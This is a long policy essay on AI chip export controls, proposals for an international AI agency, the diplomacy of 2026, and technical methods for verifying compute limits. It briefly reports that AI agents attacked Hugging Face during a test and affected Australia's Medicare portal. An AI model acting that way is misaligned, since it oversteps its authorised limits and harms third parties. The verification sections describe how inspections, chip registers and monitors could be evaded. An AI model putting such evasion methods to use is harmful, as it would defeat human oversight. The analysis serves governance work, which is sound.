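It is harder to show that the controls have made Chinese models worse. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, many commentators concluded that the controls had failed. DeepSeek reported that it had trained V3, the model underlying R1, on only 2,048 H800s. Grunewald and Fist reply that the company bought its H800s legally before October 2023, and that these were only 10–30% slower than the chips available elsewhere. On this view, DeepSeek's success revealed a gap in the 2022 rules and is poor evidence about the stricter rules that followed. Grunewald and Fist also say that DeepSeek would have built better models with better chips, which is plausible but impossible to test.

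More efficient training lets a company do more with the chips it has. But DeepSeek published its methods, so American developers with far more chips could use them too. Efficiency therefore helps China more in catching up to a fixed level of capability than in overtaking competitors who are also improving.

Rented chips were a more direct substitute. Dylan Patel, an industry analyst, said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that Malaysia had been adding about three gigawatts of data centre capacity over a few years, much of it for Chinese companies such as ByteDance. The November rule could remove much of this supply, but it is too new to have had a measurable effect.

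Chinese chips are a slower substitute, but would be a longer-lasting one. Huawei's best-known AI processors, the Ascend series, are still slower and fewer than Nvidia's. Part of Huawei's earlier supply came from TSMC in Taiwan, a serious failure of the controls. According to reports that Grunewald and Fist cite, TSMC made 2 million to 3 million Ascend dies that ended up with Huawei, enough for as many as 1.1 million finished processors.

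Beijing's treatment of the H200 shows its priorities most clearly. The chips waiting in Hong Kong have about as much processing power as all the chips smuggled into China through 2025, on Epoch AI's median estimate. China's government was willing to go without them, at least for a time, so that its own manufacturers would have customers. Beijing may consider the loss of computing power acceptable because leading Chinese models are probably still only months behind the best American ones.

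### Could several states share the control?

The same supply chain could support an international agreement, such as Belfield's bargain of advanced chips in return for oversight. The governments that host TSMC, ASML and Nvidia could enforce it through export licences. The November rule already restricts who may rent a chip abroad after it is sold. An agreement could add other conditions on use, such as a limit on the size of training runs.

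China would need to be able to check such a system for itself. In July 2025, after American lawmakers proposed location tracking, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 contained a "backdoor", which Nvidia denied. Engineers from several countries could inspect the code that runs on the chips, and each country could operate some of the servers that send the timed signals. Nvidia would have to reveal parts of its design, and the United States would have to share the information.

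The purpose of the controls is a bigger obstacle. When BIS tightened them in 2023, it said it wanted to restrict China's ability to obtain technology for its military (Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023)). That may justify denying a rival advanced chips, but it also gives the rival good reason to build its own supply chain. China had wanted its own chip industry long before 2022, but the controls have made building one more urgent. In 2024 its government set up a third national chip fund with 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion.

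China has also copied the American method. In October 2025 it announced export rules for foreign products that contain small amounts of Chinese rare earths, then suspended them a month later after a deal with Washington. After the US rule on rented chips, China's commerce ministry promised unspecified countermeasures, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

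An agreement that relied on TSMC, ASML and Nvidia would be much less effective once China could make comparable chips in large numbers. While its chips are still ahead, the United States could offer China better ones in return for inspections. But China has been turning away Nvidia's H200 chips even without an inspection requirement, so the United States would probably have to offer something newer. The AI Overwatch Act, which congressional leaders have agreed to attach to the defence bill, would bar sales to China of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months.

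## The proposal for an AI agency, from OpenAI's essay of 2023 to the Finnish-Norwegian call of 2026

The United States decides almost alone which countries may buy the most advanced AI chips. Countries could make these decisions jointly through an international agency and use them to enforce safety rules. People often call this idea an "IAEA for AI", but they have used the phrase for very different bodies, from an office that compares safety tests to an inspectorate that can enter data centres.

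### Four designs from 2023 and 2024

Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, who then led OpenAI, made the idea famous in May 2023 with an essay, *Governance of superintelligence*. They thought that AI might surpass experts in most fields within ten years and that the world would eventually need an authority similar to the IAEA. The authority would cover any project above a threshold of capability or compute. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether a developer met safety standards and restrict how the developer used a model. Companies could start applying such rules voluntarily, and individual countries could then make them law. Projects below the threshold would stay free of licences and audits. The essay did not explain who would belong to the authority or what would happen if a developer refused an inspection. A few weeks later Guterres said that he would favour such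 an agency, but that only UN members could create it.

*International Institutions for Advanced AI*, published in July 2023 by Lewis Ho of Google DeepMind, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, divided the work among four institutions. A commission of experts would establish what is known about the risks, much as the UN's Scientific Panel now does. A governance organisation would set standards, help states apply them and perhaps monitor compliance. A public-private partnership would give poorer countries access to advanced AI, and a joint research project would give safety researchers the compute and models they need. Ho and colleagues recognised that these aims can conflict, because a body that spreads advanced AI may also spread its dangers. The IAEA has had the same difficulty with civilian nuclear technology.

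A month later, Robert Trager, a political scientist who had also worked on that paper, published *International Governance of Civilian AI* with another group of colleagues. It proposed an organisation that would certify states instead of companies. Its staff would check whether a country had adequate rules for AI and enforced them. The country's own regulator would inspect the companies, so foreign officials would not need to see any trade secrets. Members would refuse to import products that relied on AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries AI chips.

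Civil aviation already works partly this way. In 2015 the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, found serious gaps in Thailand's supervision of its airlines. Japan and South Korea blocked new routes by Thai airlines, and the United States did so later that year. Thailand had to reform its regulator to get its rating back. The method would be much harder to use against the United States. If Washington failed certification, members would have to stop buying American software and cloud services, and few could manage without them.

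Belfield would start with national laws. Companies would notify their government before a frontier training run, later submit a risk assessment, and eventually perhaps wait for approval, as rocket companies already do before a launch. An International AI Agency would then grow out of cooperation between government testing institutes. The institutes would evaluate models, agree on safeguards through the AI summits, monitor whether states complied and finally try out inspections of data centres. A separate Secure Chips Agreement would penalise states without a certified regime by barring them from importing advanced chips. Its members would first give every such chip a unique number in a registry, then track who held it and carry out random audits.

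Belfield also describes a project in which the United States, its allies and private companies would train frontier models together at secure sites. Other frontier projects would gradually join, and agreements with adversaries would come last. This partly revives the Baruch Plan, and China would probably object, as the Soviet Union did then, because allies of the United States would control the project.

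| | Members | What it would control | Inspection | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's essay (2023) | Not specified | Projects above a capability or compute threshold | Inspections, audits and tests | Limits on use; none specified for refusing |
| Ho and colleagues (2023), governance organisation | States | How states apply common standards | Possible monitoring | None of its own |
| Trager and colleagues (2023) | States | National regulation of civilian AI | Audits of states, whose regulators inspect companies | Loss of certification, then trade restrictions |
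| Belfield | States, starting with US allies | Frontier training and advanced chips | Data centre inspections in the last phase | No imports of advanced chips |
| Finnish-Norwegian call (2026) | Open to all UN members | Frontier models | "Verification", not defined | None |

The most convincing proposals for enforcement come from Trager and colleagues and from Belfield. In their designs, the agency only has to establish whether a state complies. The member states impose the penalty, using trade powers they already have.

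### The call of 21 September

In 2024 the UN's advisory body put off the question of an AI agency. Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, and Jonas Gahr Støre, the prime minister of Norway, reopened it on 21 September 2026 with a joint statement of less than a page. The Finnish presidency published the text as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

The leaders who signed the call want companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory pre-release tests and enough access for independent evaluators. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. According to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026),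 the thresholds and other details still have to be negotiated. The leaders did not mention penalties, which a separate draft treaty on superintelligence tries to define.

The published text has 22 names from 20 states, because Stubb and the Finnish prime minister both signed and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission. Reports of "more than 20 countries", for example in Mint's *‘Russia hoax’! Trump rejects ‘globalist scheme’ to control AI at UNGA speech*, are slightly too high. The United States, China, Britain and France were not on the original list. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* mentioned France's absence in its headline. Macron launched the Paris Call seven weeks later. The five other countries that signed it on the first day had all signed the Finnish-Norwegian text, so the two initiatives have much the same supporters.

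These 20 states own little of the world's AI compute, but some have other means of influence. The Netherlands could refuse to export ASML's machines, and Germany is home to Zeiss, which makes the mirrors inside them. Singapore and the United Arab Emirates host large data centres. None of these governments offered to use its position to support the proposed institution.

The leaders ask companies for "mandatory" testing, but only a government can make a test mandatory, and most of the leading developers are in countries that did not sign the call. Testing before release would also have come too late to prevent the summer's worst incidents. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so an agency would need rules on how developers run their tests as well as on the results.

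### When would the states meet?

A capability threshold is better targeted than a compute threshold because it is based on what a model can do. But Belfield points out that governments often learn of a capability only after a company has trained the model, or even released it. This is why lawmakers have relied on compute, which a company can estimate before training starts. If states meet after a model has crossed a capability threshold, the model will already exist and somebody could steal its weights.

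Members might also disagree about whether a model had crossed the threshold. Suppose they agreed to meet once a model could complete a certain kind of cyberattack in half its attempts. If a model's true success rate is 50% and testers give it 20 independent attempts, its score will fall between about 28% and 72% in 95% of such tests. With 400 attempts, the range narrows to about 45–55%. The developer could still lower the score by giving the model poor tools or too little time. An agency would therefore have to specify the test in detail and ensure that someone other than the developer could repeat it.

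An agreement to meet would still be useful because governments would have decided in advance what was serious enough to discuss, so a company or its home state could not dismiss the matter as routine. The institution would also need its own staff to prepare options before the meeting, since ministers who had only just learned of a model could do little except ask for more time.

### What the executives asked of the Security Council

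Two days after the call, France convened the UN Security Council to discuss AI. The Council had also discussed it in 2023 and 2024, but this time the main speakers included the heads of companies whose systems had caused trouble.

Altman told the Council that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone". He said elected governments should help shape them, and compared the situation with earlier times when rival countries cooperated over a powerful new technology, Arab News reported. The passages that news outlets quoted were much less specific than the 2023 essay.

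Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made more specific requests. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) lists four: an agreement against using AI to develop biological weapons, common standards for testing models, better evaluation and verification, and an international system for reporting serious incidents. He also promised that Anthropic would "slow down as much as necessary" to make each system safe. Governments could do everything on his list without giving a new agency the power to stop a training run.

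Clément Delangue, a co-founder of Hugging Face, the victim of the attack, said his company had used a Chinese AI model to defend itself because comparable American tools had more restrictions, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. A global agency that made every developer block advanced hacking requests would also have made it harder for Hugging Face to respond, unless it allowed exceptions for defenders.

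Bengio told the Council that the race "is not a law of nature" and that governments should not accept the companies' claim that they are trapped in it. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control* reports that he also urged governments to agree on binding rules. He could not have put this in a report of the UN's Scientific Panel, which may not prescribe policy.

France and Britain supported international rules. Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister, compared AI with the early atomic age, according to an AP report carried by ABC News, *For the sake of humanity, please control the AI technology we created* (2026). Ed Miliband, his British counterpart, said in his *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that governments could not "outsource to private companies" their duty to protect people. He wanted rigorous tests of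 frontier models, a clear view of what the companies are doing and stronger defences for the cases that tests miss. He also set out a plan to seek one set of global principles and standards through the G20.

### The American case for national rules

President Trump had told the General Assembly the day before that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that international dialogue was acceptable but must not "drift towards global governance".

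Part of the argument is about democracy. According to MeriTalk, Kratsios said that the American people's representatives would regulate on their behalf, and told other governments to do the same for their own people. Voters can remove legislators who write bad rules, but not the board of a world agency. At the UN, unelected governments would also help write rules for American citizens.

Kratsios also argued that you "cannot govern technology you do not understand". The US government works with frontier developers on testing and has set up clearinghouses where companies and agencies coordinate fixes for software weaknesses. Most countries have nothing comparable. They could build their own expertise first and learn from one another's successes and mistakes. If a global regulator made a mistake, every country would have to live with it. Kratsios had warned in New Delhi in February that "bureaucracies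 and centralized control" would keep AI from bringing a better future, Common Dreams reported.

This is a serious argument, and the slow start of the UN's own bodies supports it, but it works best for a country that has AI companies to regulate. Australia can pass its own laws, but it still depended on OpenAI to learn what had happened to its Medicare portal. National rules would protect Australians from an American AI agent only if the American rules were strict enough, and Trump has argued that the United States needs no new laws specific to AI.

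The United States also controls a good deal abroad. Its November rule on rented chips, for example, binds data centre operators in other countries without the consent of the people affected. Washington rejects giving others a say in such decisions.

### China's alternative

Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, told the Council that "certain major powers" wanted to keep their technological lead through monopoly. According to dpa-AFX, he warned that rival blocs would produce incompatible technical standards and make the world less safe. He said AI should not become a "rich people's game" and called for more open-source AI. He also said large technology companies should accept legal regulation and public oversight.

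China's argument appeals to countries that have to buy their AI from abroad, such as Kenya and Brazil, whatever China's motives are. A government can lose access to a closed American model overnight, as foreign users of Anthropic's newest models did in June, but it can keep its copy of an open-weight model. However, no agency can control those copies, so a country that wants to be able to stop dangerous models must also want some limit on publishing them.

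China has also proposed its own institution. In July 2025 Li Qiang, the Chinese premier, announced plans for a World AI Cooperation Organization at a conference in Shanghai, where it would probably have its headquarters. President Xi Jinping promoted the idea at a summit of Pacific economies that autumn. Chinese officials said the organisation would encourage joint innovation, help developing countries and bring national rules and technical standards closer together. These aims resemble the IAEA's work of spreading technology more than its inspections. Hosting the headquarters would also give China influence over the standards, which may matter more to Beijing than the organisation's formal powers.

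China and the United States disagree about who should lead, but neither has offered to admit foreign inspectors to its companies' data centres. An agency on Belfield's model would need both to do so.

### What Washington and Beijing chose

Trump received Xi at the White House the day after the Security Council meeting. The two governments then announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for warning each other about incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, neither of which commits the two countries to limit anything. The American text uses "Super Intelligence", Trump's new name for AI, while the Chinese text keeps the old name. The next exchange is due "by November 2026" according to the American text and "in November" according to the Chinese one.

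US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a November speech that the dialogue had begun, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He expected the two countries to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and keeping them under human control. He described the incident channel as still being set up.

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva to discuss AI in May 2024, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. A warning channel is a useful addition. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power company, officials in Beijing might mistake it for a deliberate attack by the US government, and a quick explanation could prevent retaliation. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline for similar reasons in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile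 crisis.

Such a channel works only if both sides answer it. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A government also can't warn others about an incident it doesn't know about, and OpenAI was slow to discover what its agents had done to Hugging Face and Medicare. An American law requiring AI companies to report incidents would make the channel much more useful to China, but other countries would gain nothing unless somebody passed the warnings on to them.

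In the United States, Trump chose a voluntary agreement. On 29 September he and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. AP reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. Microsoft and Amazon, which own many of the chips that OpenAI and Anthropic use, were not among the six companies.

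The accord could give outsiders a better view of the companies, depending on what the auditors are allowed to see and who gets their reports. The American record on financial audits is a reason for some caution. Companies listed on US stock exchanges had needed outside auditors for decades when the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001. Enron's auditor had approved misleading accounts, and Congress then created a public board to inspect auditors. Nobody has comparable legal power over the accord's auditors.

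### Can an agency control something that spreads?

Belfield's design depends on the best models continuing to need enormous amounts of compute. GPT-4 took about 10,000 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and he thought another increase of that size was possible by 2030. Regulators would then need to watch only five to ten companies. He concedes that his proposals would be much less attractive if better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, weakened the link between capability and large data centres.

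Better algorithms are already a problem for any fixed threshold. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. The estimate is uncertain, and the trend may not continue. At the speeds assumed earlier for an H100, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would occupy 10,000 chips for about nine and a half months. If the trend did continue, the compute needed would halve six times in four years, and a developer could then get the same result in the same time with about 156 chips. A medium-sized company could afford these, and a registry of large data centres might not include them.

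An agency could lower its threshold each year, but it would soon be supervising thousands of companies and universities. It seems more realistic for it to concentrate on the newest models and accept that others will reproduce them later. This would give governments a few years, or perhaps only months, to repair vulnerable software and prepare other defences before a dangerous capability became common. That delay would be valuable, but a promise of permanent control would go too far. The IAEA can promise more lasting control because enriching uranium has not become 64 times easier every four years, as reproducing an AI capability has.

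### Would the companies write their own rules?

OpenAI's response to the EU's planned AI Act gives sceptics some reason to doubt its proposal. Two days after the essay appeared, Altman said the company might leave Europe if it could not comply with the Act, a remark he soon withdrew. The following month TIME reported that OpenAI had lobbied European officials in 2022 to keep general-purpose models such as GPT-3 out of the Act's high-risk category. A company can sincerely want a world agency some day and still oppose a particular law now, but supporting a distant agency costs it nothing, while a law that is nearly finished may cost it a lot.

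Large developers could also benefit from strict rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. The three OpenAI leaders addressed this by proposing to exempt projects below the threshold. Belfield adds that compliance would cost little compared with a frontier training run. Both replies are reasonable as long as the threshold stays high, but better algorithms will push it down.

Expertise is the more difficult problem, because few people outside the leading companies know how to test a frontier model. An agency would have to hire from those companies or take their advice. At the International Maritime Organization, one of the bodies that Trager and colleagues took as a model, staff of the private Virginia company that runs the Marshall Islands' ship registry have even represented the country in negotiations. To limit companies' influence, an AI agency could bar them from national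 delegations, publish the advice they give it and make its evaluators wait before taking a job with a developer.

Refusing to regulate would not remove the companies' influence, because they would then make the rules themselves, as the voluntary texts of 2026 show. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that several leading developers signed the Paris Call, but that the French safety group CeSIA said it lacked teeth.

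### A body without the two largest powers

An agency of the 20 states that signed the September call would have few frontier developers to inspect. It could test models that companies sell in its members' markets, collect incident reports and train officials. This work is useful, but the EU's AI Office already does some of it and has legal powers to back it up.

Supporters can reply that important states sometimes join late. France and China did not join the NPT until 1992, more than two decades after it took effect, when its inspection system was already working. A small group could write the standards now and have them ready if a serious accident changes opinion in Washington or Beijing, which may well happen. The precedent is only partly encouraging, though, because the two strongest nuclear powers had supported the NPT from the beginning.

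A group that tried to force the issue would take a considerable risk. The United States has sanctioned staff of the International Criminal Court, which it never joined, and could do the same to inspectors who caused trouble for American companies. A large group of allies that it needs for chips, bases and markets would be harder to punish.

Washington might accept some of Belfield's early phases even now. Kratsios told the Council that it should focus on sharing best practices and building domestic capacity, according to The Indian Express. Government institutes could compare their tests of frontier models as part of that work. An American administration that objects to global governance would resist once the institutes began to judge whether states complied. Members could therefore make progress on the tests before they had to settle the dispute about the agency.

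### The UN, the G7 or the G20

An agency set up through the UN would have members from every region, and small states would trust it more than a group of rich states. But negotiation among 193 governments, most of which have no advanced chips, would be slow. The founders could limit the delay by giving the agency its own treaty and governing board, as the IAEA has, so that the General Assembly would not run it. If they relied on the Security Council for penalties, its permanent members could still veto them.

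The G7 could act faster. Its members include the United States, Japan and four large European economies, and most host leading AI research or chip suppliers. But China is not a member, and it would see G7 rules as the "us-versus-them clique" that Fu described. Even close partners differ on method. According to Libnanews, Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed after the Paris Call meeting that states could take different approaches to monitoring models.

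Britain prefers to work through the G20, which includes both the United States and China. It takes over the group's presidency in December, and Andy Burnham, the prime minister, wants members to agree on a "Manchester Compact". He described four guardrails to a parliamentary committee on 30 November, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Under these, people must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly, and independent experts must be able to check how they manage those risks. AI must also serve good purposes such as medicine and stay out of the hands of bad actors. The British AI Security Institute is to publish details of possible international standards before the leaders meet in Miami later in December.

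There is a good precedent for using the G20. In 2009, after the financial crisis, its leaders met in London under Gordon Brown and created the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates standards for banks and other financial companies. The board has no legal power over any bank. Its members apply the standards through their own laws and review one another's progress. This resembles the scheme of Trager and colleagues, in which national regulators would do the inspections.

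But the finance ministers of 2009 already had regulators with access to banks' records and a crisis that was hurting all of them. Burnham has neither advantage to the same degree. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek summary of a Politico report, says he will probably avoid any major step in Miami and begin private talks, aiming for an agreement at the Manchester summit in November 2027. A senior figure familiar with the British discussions described the plan as almost a "coalition of the willing". Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) also supports the G20 route, provided the United States and China take part.

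The G20 would leave out many of the governments that have done most to promote an agency. Only five of the 20 states behind the September call are members (Australia, Canada, Germany, South Africa and Türkiye), although the EU also has a seat. Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Singapore are not members. Attendance can also depend on the host's goodwill. In November 2025, Trump said he would not invite South Africa to Miami. Britain could invite the missing countries to Manchester as guests, and it would have good reason to start with the Netherlands, which could do more than any other guest to control the supply of chips.

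## Checking compliance: counting chips and inspecting data centres

An AI agency would need a rule it could check. Suppose its members agreed that nobody may use more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train a model without notifying the agency first. The agency would have to be able to catch a state or company that reports most of its work truthfully but hides one large run.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into four checks. The agency must confirm that a declared model came from the training its developer described, and that it performs in tests as the developer claims. It must also confirm that nobody secretly ran other large computing jobs in known data centres, and that nobody is running a data centre the agency doesn't know about.

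### How many chips a secret run needs

An H100 running at the speed assumed earlier (40% of about 10¹⁵ operations a second) does about 3.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a day. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP therefore takes about 2.9 million chip-days, or roughly 29,000 chips for 100 days. Each H100 draws up to 700 watts, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* puts the power of a whole site at about twice that of its chips, so the run would need about 40 megawatts.

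The world had about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) implies about 12 million in mid-2025. According to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, the total grew 2.6 times over the following year, which gives roughly 31 million by mid-2026. The secret run would use less than one chip in a thousand.

The result depends heavily on the training limit. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which set strict limits on training, from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP.

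| Limit on a run (FLOP) | H100s needed for 100 days | Site power | Share of 31 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 290 | 0.4 MW | 0.001% |
| 10²⁵ | 2,900 | 4 MW | 0.01% |
| 10²⁶ | 29,000 | 40 MW | 0.1% |
| 10²⁷ | 290,000 | 400 MW | 1% |

A patient developer needs fewer chips. Spread over a year, the run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 7,900 chips and 11 megawatts.

An error of 1% in the world total would amount to 310,000 chips, enough for ten such runs at once. Most of Epoch AI's estimates could be too high or too low by a factor of 1.5. If the agency used the statistical test that nuclear inspectors apply to missing plutonium, with a 95% chance of noticing 29,000 missing chips and a false alarm one year in twenty, the standard error of its count could be no more than about 8,800 chips, or 0.03% of the stock. Sales figures will never be that precise, so the agency would need a register of individual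 chips.

### Registering the chips

New chips are easier to count. TSMC makes nearly all the leading ones and also does most of the advanced packaging that joins a processor to its high-speed memory, which only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make. Inspectors at a handful of factories could record each chip's number and follow it through testing and shipping to a declared data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this feasible today. They add that, in the worst case, governments could halt production at factories that inspectors cannot monitor.

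Chips already sold are harder to register. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to particular companies. It attributes another 1.1 million to Chinese owners as a group, and the remaining 3.4 million belong to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown ones. Koopmanschap and Barten guess that about a million chips would remain unaccounted for after more research, enough for more than 30 of the runs in the example. Epoch AI's ownership figures exclude smuggled chips and include worn-out ones. A register would need to require proof of scrapping, because otherwise an owner could report working chips as scrap and keep them.

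The concentration of ownership makes compliance easier to check. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, 72% of the compute sold since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. The agency could therefore register four fifths of the world's compute with the consent of two governments, although neither has offered it.

Paperwork alone won't keep the register accurate. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, rate shipping documents as weak evidence because sellers can forge them and resellers are hard to follow. They have more confidence in random return requests, which nobody yet uses for export controls. The seller asks the buyer to send back particular chips at short notice, and a buyer who has diverted those chips can't comply. If 5% of a buyer's chips are gone, a random request for 59 has a 95%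 chance of including at least one missing chip. Timed signals, which show roughly where a chip is, could supplement these requests between visits.

### Visiting declared data centres

In the inspection Avellar and Grunewald describe, the operator first sends a floor plan, delivery records, a list of serial numbers and the names of the staff who will attend. On site, inspectors compare a random sample of serial numbers with the list. They can also leave cameras behind to show whether chips are moved later. None of this requires new technology, but the owner and the host government must let the inspectors in.

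In the Supermicro case, US prosecutors allege that the defendants filled a site with dummy servers bearing manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers to deceive inspectors after the real servers had gone to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Inspectors should therefore check that the machines run, examine the stickers for tampering and confirm who their guides are. Video inspections are cheaper, but an operator could stage them or use AI to fake the footage.

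The number of large sites is manageable. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide. Companies have built many more since, but the IAEA already covers over 1,400 nuclear facilities. The 2023 estimate for data centres above 0.1 megawatts is much higher, at 10,000 to 30,000. If each of 20,000 sites took ten days of an inspector's time per year, as a nuclear facility does on average, inspecting them all would require about 14 times the IAEA's current field effort.

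### Finding sites that nobody declared

Analysts can use satellite images to find large data centres without anyone's permission, mainly by looking for cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s gives off about 10 megawatts of heat but fits into a building of about 2,000 square metres. Cooling towers are rare on buildings of that size, so an analyst would notice them. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of air-cooled units as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit into a shipping container.

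Koopmanschap and Barten draw on a test of software that searches satellite images for data centres. The software found every site in the sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. They acknowledge that this is a single public study and that intelligence agencies may do better. The test used sites that nobody had tried to hide. They cannot rule out that deliberate concealment could keep sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips secret, a range that includes the 29,000 in the example.

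Electricity records can reveal a load that stays high day and night, if the utility hands them over, but aluminium smelters, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines have similar loads. In the United States, officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency sites with a combined capacity of over 10,000 megawatts, or 250 times what the secret run would need. An operator with its own gas turbines would not appear in a utility's records. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found no published study of how often power data would raise a false alarm about training.

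### What the chips are computing

After inspectors locate the chips, they still have to find out what the chips are doing. Baker and colleagues propose three technical layers of evidence: records made by the chips, taps on the network between them, and outside sensors such as power meters.

**Records on the chip.** An H100 already has counters for its calculations, network traffic and power use. Its designers added them to help find faults, so an owner who controls the chip's basic software could probably falsify the readings. Safer designs exist on paper. Ansari describes one in which 10,000 small security blocks spread across the chip would each hold an allowance that shrinks as the chip works. The chip would need a new licence when the allowance ran out. The blocks would take up less than 1% of an H100's transistors.

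On-chip records could eventually leave the smallest margin of error, but they require trust in whoever designed and made the chip. China would have to trust Nvidia's counters, and the United States Huawei's. Ansari cites an estimate that the technology would take 18 months to four years to develop, with another four years before enough of the new chips are in use.

In a large training run, each group of chips works out corrections to the model's weights from its share of the data, and the groups then combine their corrections over a network. A tap on the network could record this traffic, and a trusted computer could check whether the declared job would have produced it. Engineers could add taps to existing data centres, although the strongest versions need redesigned hardware next to the chips. One such design puts each chip and a guard processor together in a case that reveals or resists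 tampering. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) say they think engineers could design and test a version in under two years.

Scher and Thiergart also like the simpler method of slowing down the connections between groups of chips. Groups of 128 chips could have fast links inside the group and a very slow link to everything else. In an invented example, the slow link is limited to 10 megabytes a second. A group that writes 100,000 tokens (short pieces of words) a second, at 4 bytes each, sends out 0.4 megabytes a second, well under the limit. Training a model with 100 billion weights would require sending about 200 gigabytes of corrections at each step, which would take about five and a half hours. A run of 50,000 steps would spend over 30 years sending data.

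But in 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind described DiLoCo, a training method in which groups of chips combine their work only about once every 500 steps. In the invented case this would cut the delay from 30 years to 23 days. The agency could lower the limit to 1 megabyte a second, which would raise the delay to 230 days, but developers could then compress the corrections. A speed limit makes cheating slower and more expensive, but inspectors would have to keep adjusting it.

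A developer could save its model's weights at regular intervals, along with the code and data it used in between. Inspectors would later pick some intervals at random, repeat the work on a computer that both sides trust, and check whether the result matches the next saved weights. If a run had 10,000 intervals and the developer had falsified 1% of them, repeating 300 would give inspectors a 95% chance of catching at least one and use 3% of the original computation.

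The same calculation can give slightly different results on different chips, so inspectors who rerun a developer's calculation would have to allow some deviation, and a developer could try to hide cheating within that margin. It might also design its code and data so that the rerun appears to confirm a false account. Nobody has yet built a computing cluster that both the US and Chinese governments would trust to run these checks.

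Repeating the declared work does not rule out undeclared work. To do that, inspectors would have to add up the chip-hours of all declared jobs and compare the total with the site's capacity, estimated from its power use. Cloud companies already record chip-hours for billing. However, a small discrepancy could hide a large run. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would have taken only 1.7% of their capacity over 100 days. If OpenAI reported that its chips had worked at 35% of their maximum speed when they had achieved 40%, the difference would be enough for seven such runs. Baker and colleagues list estimating a site's true capacity among the unsolved problems.

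Software can also sort jobs by their pattern of power and network use. Ansari reports 95% accuracy at recognising AI training in cooperative settings. If an agency used a tool of that accuracy to look for 10 banned runs among 10,000 jobs, it would probably catch nine or ten and wrongly flag about 500 others. Nobody has systematically tested such tools against operators who disguise their jobs.

### Staff, whistleblowers and spies

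The other three layers rely on people, and an agency could start using them soonest. A whistleblower may know about a hidden site, a false record or an undeclared model. Inspectors can interview staff separately and look for contradictions, and governments can share what their intelligence services have learned.

These methods depend on how many people know about the violation and how loyal or frightened they are. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a technician at Israel's Dimona reactor, gave a British newspaper photographs of the country's secret nuclear weapons work. Israeli agents abducted him, and he spent 18 years in prison. An agency that wants AI engineers to take similar risks would have to offer confidential channels and a safe place to live. Another weakness is that other countries can seldom check intelligence reports, such as the American claims about Iraqi weapons in 2003.

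### How ready the methods are

| Method | What it can detect | Whose cooperation it needs | How it can fail | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Chips missing from declared stock | Chipmakers, owners, their governments | Unknown older chips, forged papers | Could start now |
| Site inspection | Missing or dummy chips | Owner and host state | Staged sites, refusal of entry | Ready |
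| Satellites | Undeclared sites above about 10 MW | Nobody's | Small or hidden sites | Ready |
| Power records | Large constant loads | Utilities | Private generators, similar industries | Ready for rough checks |
| Network taps and speed limits | Large training at a known site | Owner and host state | Tampering, training with little traffic | Some designs testable within two years |
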